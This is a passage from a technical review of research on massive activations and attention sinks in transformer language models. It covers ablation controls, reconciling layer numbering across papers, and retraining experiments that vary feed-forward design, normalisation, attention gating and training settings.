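Many published controls match the number of things removed but not the size of the change. The random-vector experiment by Mao and colleagues is an exception, because the inputs they compared contained the same 2,048 numbers in a slightly different order and so had the same norm. Without their calculation from the weights, two control channels would be weak evidence. If 20% of all channels could produce the spike, two channels chosen at random would both fail to produce it 64% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of channels can produce it, 29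 randomly chosen channels would all have to fail.

### Rescaling after the spike has gone

Removing a large spike changes every other channel that the next block reads. For example, a token with 2,560 in one of its 4,096 channels and 0.5 in the rest has a root mean square of about 40. The table gives the values after normalisation, without the learned factors, for the intact token and three altered versions.

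| Version | Spike channel | Each other channel |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 64 | 0.0125 |
| Spike removed | 0 | 1 |
| Spike removed, divisor kept at 40 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Spike kept, other channels enlarged | 64 | 1 |

An ordinary ablation compares only the first two versions, which differ in both columns. The third and fourth versions each change only one column. If a later FFN writes a large value in the second and fourth versions but not in the third, it is responding to the enlarged channels, not to the absence of the spike.

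This could happen with either a real backup or an accidental response, so the channels and signs of the new value still matter. The third version also has a drawback, because its whole vector has an abnormal norm of 0.8 instead of 64.

The same confusion can affect attention results. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that after normalisation, a spike token's vector consists almost entirely of its spike channels, so its key in a given head usually varies in only one or two dimensions. Removing the spike removes that nearly constant key and also lets thousands of other channels shape a new one.

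### Telling a trigger from a writer by restoring it

A trace can show that an upstream trigger writes nothing large itself, but not how it acts on the step-up FFN. To test this, a researcher can restore the trigger block's normal output only in the input to the step-up FFN during the ablated run.

Suppose zeroing the attention block of layer 1 lowers the spike from 2,600 to 0.4, and the block's output is then restored only in the input to the step-up FFN. If the spike returns to 2,600, the attention block acts on that FFN directly. If it rises only to 900, the blocks in between must normally process the signal too. If it stays at 0.4, the FFN is triggered entirely by what those blocks do with the attention output.

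Restoring the massive activation itself, as Yu and colleagues did in Llama-7B, instead measures how much of the later damage comes from losing it.

### When many prompts amount to one test

More prompts don't necessarily make a localisation more reliable. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced their models on 7,500 grade-school maths problems, then on 5,000 examples drawn from code, general prose and harder mathematics. The BOS norm rose at the same layer throughout. This is guaranteed when every text starts with the same BOS token, so the thousands of texts amount to one observation for locating the spike. The texts are useful for studying attention sinks, which also depend on the other tokens.

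Ablating the step-up block on texts with different first tokens, a full stop in mid-text or a repeated word would test whether the result holds across inputs. The replacement values also need to vary, since a result may hold only for zeros.

These papers trace massive activations in many models but test the effect of removing or altering components in only a few, so the intervention results have rarely been repeated across models. Mao and colleagues located the step-up FFN in six models but intervened on the gating channel in only one. Shi and colleagues give a location for ten models but removed components in only one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ablated FFNs in three models, the most among the whole-block ablations.

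### Putting published locations on one scale

Comparing locations between papers requires knowing what each paper counts and where it starts.

Sun and colleagues (2026) count two blocks per layer and number the blocks from 1. Their results confirm that the numbering starts at 1, because Llama 3 8B has 64 blocks and its step-down block is number 64. Mao and colleagues state that they count layers from 0. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use "layer 0" and "the first layer" for the same ablation, so they also count from 0.

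Shi and colleagues don't say whether their numbering starts from 0 or 1, so the table gives both readings, with the one starting from 1 first.

| Model | Paper | Published location | Layer, counted from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Sun and colleagues (2026) | Block 4 | 2 |
| | Mao and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sun and colleagues (2026) | Blocks 8 and 10 | 4 and 5 |
| | Shi and colleagues | 4 | 4 or 5 |
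| Qwen3-8B | Sun and colleagues (2026) | Block 14 | 7 |
| | Shi and colleagues | 7 | 7 or 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (based on Llama 3.1 8B) | Mao and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shi and colleagues | 6 | 6 or 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Shi and colleagues | 7 | 7 or 8 |

We can infer the layer numbering from one model and test it on the others. Choosing the numbering that agrees with other papers and then counting the agreement as evidence would be circular. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that Shi and colleagues count layers from 1. With that numbering, their layer 4 for Qwen2.5-7B matches the first of the two step-up FFNs found by Sun and colleagues (2026), and their layer 2 for Mistral-7B matches the layer in which three other groups found the responsible neurons.

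For Phi-3-mini, Yu and colleagues and Oh and colleagues both point to layer 3, while Shi and colleagues give layer 2. If Shi and colleagues counted layers from 0, these results would agree, but those for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B no longer would. Shi and colleagues therefore more likely counted from 1, though their layer numbers may not be exact for every model.

The agreement is good for LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only difference is whether there are one or two step-up FFNs.

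### Why the Llama 3 results disagree

The locations for the Llama 3 family range from layer 1 to layer 7 or 8. A difference in layer numbering could shift a location by one, so it can't explain the gap between layer 2 and layer 6.

Differences between checkpoints are also unlikely to explain the later locations. The same two neurons in layer 2 stand out in both Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training Llama 3.1 8B. If the layer 6 result were also right, the source would have been in layer 2 in Llama 3, in layer 6 in Llama 3.1, and in the same two layer 2 neurons again after DeepSeek's training. Training could have caused smaller changes, but a return to the same two neurons would be a remarkable coincidence.

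Different inputs might explain a difference between layers 1 and 2, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used a BOS token and Mao and colleagues didn't. The inputs probably don't explain the layer 6 result. In Llama 3.1 8B, Peng and colleagues found that almost all heads treat the first token as a sink by layer 3, with or without a BOS token. If the spike formed in layer 6, those sinks would have to exist for several layers before the spike did.

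That is possible, because Shi and colleagues observed an attention sink in the emergence layer of Qwen3-4B, where attention runs before the FFN that writes the spike. But their Llama result also conflicts with the trace by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who describe LLaMA3 8B as an extreme outlier because the BOS token has very large activations in almost every layer. A spike that first formed in layer 6 of 32 would be missing from the first five layers.

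The criterion for choosing a layer is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. Unlike Mao and colleagues, Shi and colleagues give no numerical rule. They describe the emergence layer as the one where activations grow several hundredfold, but also as the one where the token's norm reaches its maximum.

Those descriptions can select different layers when the plateau is nearly flat. Suppose a token's norm is 1 after layer 1, 300 after layer 2, and then rises slowly to a peak of 301.5 after layer 6. The jump is in layer 2, but the maximum is in layer 6. This would explain the result only if they used the maximum for Llama, and their description of a several-hundredfold jump suggests they didn't. The published list may also contain an error. Whatever the reason, the evidence for a source in the first two layers is much stronger.

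A numbering error could make layer 1 appear to be the source in the ablation of LLaMA3 8B. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the Qwen2 7B stages in the same layers that Sun and colleagues (2026) give for Qwen2.5 7B, and shifting the numbering by one layer would break that match.

Layers 1 and 2 may both contribute to the large BOS norm in LLaMA3 8B. Removing the layer 1 FFN's output kept the norm ordinary throughout the model, which wouldn't happen if layer 2 wrote a large value independently. But Yona and colleagues reduced the BOS norm in the Instruct version by zeroing neurons in layer 2. The layer 1 FFN may trigger the layer 2 FFN when the text begins with a BOS token, which would explain both results.

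Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model in the family, shows a compatible pattern. 木谷 and colleagues saw BOS activations of at most about 100 in layer 1 and apparently larger ones in the next two layers. A value near 100 would dominate layer 2's normalised input, so it could plausibly act as a trigger.

A small experiment could test this by recording what the first two FFNs of Llama 3 8B add to each spike channel on the BOS token, then removing each FFN alone and both together. If the layer 1 FFN is mainly a trigger, its own contribution will be much smaller than the drop in the spike when it is removed, and the interaction will be negative. If it writes nearly the whole spike, removing the layer 2 FFN will make little difference. Repeating the runs without a BOS token would show whether the layer 2 FFN can then produce the spike without the trigger, as the results from Mao and colleagues suggest.

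### A checklist for judging a claimed source

- Did the researchers measure the signed value in the spike channel, or only a norm, an attention score or the model's accuracy?
- Does the block's recorded output contain the large value? If not, the block may be a trigger.
- What replaced the output, and does the result hold for a second replacement that contains neither the spike nor its usual trigger?
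- How large was the value that remained in each later layer, up to the step-down blocks?
- If a large value remained, did the researchers remove its suspected writer together with the original block?
- Did the control change the token's vector by as much as the ablation did?
- Could the result come from the larger ordinary channels that normalisation produces once the spike has gone?
- How many different spike tokens and models did the intervention cover, as opposed to the trace?
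- Does the paper state where its layer count starts, whether the text began with a BOS token, and what rule selected the layer?

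## Removing components before training instead of after

Machine learning researchers also use "ablation" to mean training a model from scratch without some component and checking whether the phenomenon still develops. In the lesion analogy, the animal grew up without the brain region instead of losing it as an adult.

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the trained full model, and $\theta_{-j}$ the weights of a model trained without component $j$. The two experiments make different comparisons:

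$$\text{after training: } a(\theta) \text{ with } a_{j \leftarrow r}(\theta) \qquad \text{before training: } a(\theta) \text{ with } a(\theta_{-j})$$

Removing a component after training compares two measurements from the same weights, so only the ablation can explain a difference. This tests whether that particular network uses the component to produce massive activations. Removing the component before training produces a second network in which every weight may differ, and tests whether a network trained this way needs the component to develop massive activations.

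Trained models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* set these activations to zero in over a dozen models. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 10.89 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. The paper found no clear way to predict which models would degrade badly, although those whose massive activations rose and fell abruptly had a weak tendency to degrade more. So even a clean ablation of a Llama model can't support a general claim about transformers.

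### Training without the usual feed-forward network

Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining experiments that bear most directly on the source of massive activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on web text, changing one part of the design or training recipe each time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which makes 10 billion, so one of these figures is presumably a misprint.

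For each model, they report perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. The table shows the results of replacing the FFN in every layer.

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
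| GeLU, two layers without a gate | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None, extra attention blocks instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Large activations developed in all four models, including the one with no FFN. Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that the FFN's design affects how efficiently a model produces these activations but doesn't cause them.

This is consistent with the evidence that an early FFN writes the spike in standard trained models. Training seems to produce large activations with whatever blocks are available. A SwiGLU or GeLU block can write the value in a single step. In models without these blocks, the value stays smaller and, according to Sun and colleagues (2026), accumulates over several layers. They publish no layer-by-layer trace of the retrained models, so it isn't clear which blocks contribute or how many.

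Quadratic amplification isn't essential to the spike, because the GeLU network lacks it and still produces a spike 88% as large as the baseline's. GeLU resembles SiLU, but without a second factor to multiply, the network's output grows only about linearly with a large input. In both GeLU and SwiGLU networks, a neuron can respond strongly to one kind of token and barely respond to the rest. A linear layer can't do this. In a model with 4,096 channels, the normalised input has a norm of 64, so a linear layer would need a row of weights with a norm of about 11 to write 688 in one step, and that row would act on every other token too.

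Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, tried a milder change in models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. They replaced SiLU with a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, so the gate could no longer amplify. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 1,300, and the final loss rose slightly, from 1.964 to 1.975. Their measure covers any large value in the residual stream, including values in channels that are large on nearly every token, so some of what it captures may not be massive activations in the usual sense.

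### Changing the normalisation

Sun and colleagues (2026) also trained three models with different normalisation. Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it enters the residual stream. The QKNorm variant keeps that output normalisation, but on the input side it normalises only the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats each channel separately:

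$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. Under RMSNorm, a spike in one channel shrinks all the others. Under DynamicTanh, it only saturates its own channel.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
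| Sandwich with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three changes greatly reduced the largest activation while leaving many attention sinks in place. Sun and colleagues (2026) treat a maximum of 520 in the sandwich model as suppression, but 637 in the attention-only model as evidence that massive activations still emerge. Those numbers are too close to support opposite conclusions. They report no median for either model, so readers can't apply the usual criterion of 1,000 times the median.

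Sandwich normalisation had this effect because the extra RMSNorm limits how much a block can add to a channel. Without learned factors, one block could add at most 64, so it would take at least nine blocks to reach 520. Learned factors can undo this limit, though, and sandwich normalisation evidently doesn't prevent massive activations in every model. Gemma-3 normalises both the input and the output of each block, yet *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* notes that its activations can exceed 65,536, the approximate limit of the float16 format, because of the normalisation at the output.

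QKNorm had the largest effect, which Sun and colleagues (2026) take to confirm that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible explanation is that the FFNs in this design read the residual stream without normalising it first. A value in the thousands would reach them at full size, so training may discourage such values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* provides some outside support for the result. It found massive activations in OLMo-7B but not in the later OLMo-2-7B, which uses a similar design.

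Three groups have trained models with DynamicTanh. They agree about the spike and disagree about the cost.

| Paper | Parameters | Largest activation, RMSNorm | Largest activation, DynamicTanh | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | 7 billion | 3,818 | 153 | Perplexity 10.1 to 10.0 |
| *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* | 1 billion | 1,416 | 47 | Accuracy 50.3% to 49.9% |
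| Qiu and colleagues (2026) | 2 billion | 6,000 | 73 | Loss 1.964 to 2.216 |

The loss increase in the last row corresponds to about 29% higher perplexity. Qiu and colleagues (2026) conclude that large activations are essential for stable training, because normalisation uses them to rescale the other channels. But Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model can be just as good without them.

Learning rates may explain much of the disagreement. The baseline of Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a peak rate of 0.0043, but their plain DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. The default rate in the 7-billion-parameter experiments was 0.0003, which may be too low for the same problem to arise. If so, replacing RMSNorm prevents a model from training at high learning rates, and whether this hurts performance depends on the training recipe.

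### Adding a gate to attention

Retraining can also remove the spike without touching the FFN or the normalisation. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each attention head's output $Y$ by a gate computed from the current token's normalised hidden state $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W_\theta)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ outputs values between 0 and 1, so a head with nothing useful to add can set its gate near 0 instead of attending to an uninformative token.

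Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their 7-billion-parameter model with several versions of the gate. They varied what the gate depends on and whether each channel, each head or only each token has a separate gate.

| Gate depends on | One gate per | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate (baseline) | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current hidden state | Channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
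| Current hidden state | Head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | Token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | Channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | Head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Gates that respond to the current hidden state lowered the largest activation by more than 90%. They nearly eliminated sinks when each channel or head had its own gate, but a single gate per token left a sink ratio of 31.2%. The other kinds of gate left most of the sinks and about half of the largest activation. The SwiGLU networks in the models with hidden-state gates were still capable of writing a huge value, but training no longer gave them weights that did so. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar drop in a much smaller model, Pythia-410M, where the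 largest activation was 17,536 in the original and 378 in a gated version.

Retraining therefore provides evidence about why training produces a spike, which is a separate question from which block writes it. For example, training with an attention gate removes the spike, even though attention does not write it in the standard model. The size of the attention heads also affects the spike indirectly. When Sun and colleagues (2026) divided the same total attention capacity into 512 heads of 8 dimensions instead of 32 heads of 128, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,205 and the sink ratio from 46.0% to 11.0%.

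### Training settings change the spike too

Sun and colleagues (2026) also varied the training recipe while keeping the architecture fixed, and the spike changed substantially. This result weakens the assumption, made in every comparison so far, that the change in architecture caused the change in the spike.

| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
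| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Longer averaging of squared gradients ($\beta_2$ = 0.999) | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Removing weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, had the largest effect. The spike more than tripled, although the model had a lower sink ratio and predicted text slightly worse.

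These results are a rough guide to which architectural effects to believe. With the architecture unchanged, the largest activation ranged from 1,447 to 12,275. The drop to about 1,900 with fixed gates is inside that range, and doubling the training data had the same effect, so the drop is weak evidence about gates. The values for the linear, attention-only, sandwich and DynamicTanh models are all well below the range. The sink ratio is harder to interpret because it varied from 18.6% to 63.3% with the recipe alone. The rise to 61.0% with DynamicTanh could easily reflect how well the recipe suited that model.

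McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied weight decay more closely, partly in a model with 51 million parameters. They found that large activations grow during training, peak and then decline. The peak magnitude was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient, so cutting weight decay to a quarter would roughly double the peak. Lower weight decay also delayed the peak, and with no weight decay they observed no peak.

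A comparison after a fixed number of tokens can therefore measure two architectures at different stages. If one design's spike peaks at 50 billion tokens and another's at 150 billion, measuring both at 100 billion could make the first design look better at suppressing spikes. The 7-billion-parameter baseline may already have passed its peak, since its spike halved when training was extended to 200 billion tokens. However, the learning rate presumably fell more slowly in that longer run, which could also explain the difference.

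Controlling the size of the weights directly has a comparable effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* tested Target Variance Rescaling, which periodically rescales weights to keep their variance near a target. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, it lowered the largest activation from 1,416 to 235 without changing the architecture, and average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.5%.

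### Do attention sinks need massive activations?

Retrained models can develop attention sinks without massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues concluded that massive activations drive sinks, because both disappeared when they removed one FFN output from LLaMA3 8B after training. The clearest case of sinks without massive activations is the 1-billion-parameter DynamicTanh model, because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports its median activation as well as its maximum. The largest activation was 47, only 26 times the median. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, but less than in the baseline.

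Both results can be right because the query and key weights in a trained LLaMA3 8B developed alongside the spike, so deleting it removes the signal they use to pick out the first token. A model that never had a spike can learn to use a different signal. The sinks in LLaMA3 8B therefore depend on what that FFN writes, but attention sinks in general don't require massive activations.

The 2026 conference paper *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. In its intervention experiments, removing the sink token's value vector restored attention sinks even with massive activations completely suppressed. That would make sense if a sink token must contribute almost nothing when other tokens attend to it. A massive activation is one way to achieve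 this, and the alternatives a model could learn might achieve it too.

The gating experiments provide weaker evidence for the separation than Qiu and colleagues (2025) suggest. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. Their figure for the largest activation is an average over layers.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
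|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On each head's output, shared across heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |

They say that gating the value vectors eliminates massive activations while sinks persist. The activation fell by 88% to a layer average of 125, so some layers were higher, and attention on the first token also fell by more than a third. The experiment shows that massive activations and sinks can change by very different amounts. The DynamicTanh models are better evidence that one can exist without the other.

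The effect of limiting activations during training also depends on the type of attention. Qiu and colleagues (2026) capped values in the residual stream while the model trained. With ordinary attention, training failed at caps of 10 and 100, and a cap of 1,000 caused frequent jumps in the loss. With gated attention, a cap of 10 raised the final loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. Capping alone therefore can't explain the failures. More likely, an ordinary model relies on large values to regulate its attention, and a gated model can use its gate instead.

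Sun and colleagues (2026) also report the reverse case, in which large activations occur with few sinks. They trained one model to predict only tokens at positions from 1,024 to 4,096. Its largest activation was 38,470, ten times the baseline, while its sink ratio fell to 13.0%. They infer that sinks develop mainly to help with short contexts. However, they measured the sink ratio on the first 64 positions of a text, where this model was never trained to predict tokens. Its heads might still form sinks at the positions it was trained on. Measuring attention from tokens beyond position 1,024 would show whether they do.

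The link between attention sinks and massive activations is also weaker in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which does not use softmax. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that sink tokens in these models rank lower in activation size than in models that use only ordinary attention, and that the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next.

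### What retraining costs and what nobody has retrained

Training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it. Training on 100 billion tokens therefore takes roughly as much computation as 300 billion single-token runs, whereas an ablation sweep of a finished model can take a few hundred such runs. Sun and colleagues (2026) published tables covering 41 separate configurations, which is an unusually large amount of training for this kind of question.

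The compute needed for training probably explains why they give one result per configuration, with no repeated runs or error bars. Repeats would help because chance affects where a spike develops. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed, and no channel ranked in the top three in more than one version. The number of spike channels, the layer where the spike first appeared and the position of the sink also varied between seeds. If a retrained model's spike appears in a different layer from the baseline's, the difference may be due to chance rather than the change in architecture.

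Results from one model may not carry over to another. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* gave each attention head an extra learned key and value, which Sun and colleagues had proposed in 2024 as a way to make massive activations unnecessary. This worked in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, but in the 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model the largest activation was 1,512, compared with 1,416 without the change. Whether the change failed in the Llama-style model depends on the measure, because the median also rose, from 0.8 to 3.1. If the largest activation and the median come from the same layer, their ratio is only about 490, which is too low to meet the paper's own criterion for a massive activation.

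The retraining experiments also remove more than the ablations of finished models do. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted one FFN's output on one token, while Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the FFN in every layer for every token. Training a model that lacks only the FFN of layer 2, with several seeds, would match the ablation more closely. If the spike then developed in layer 3, the position of the source would depend largely on which FFN is available early enough. Tracing the attention-only model block by block would take much less compute, since that model already exists, and would show whether its value of 637 builds up over several layers.
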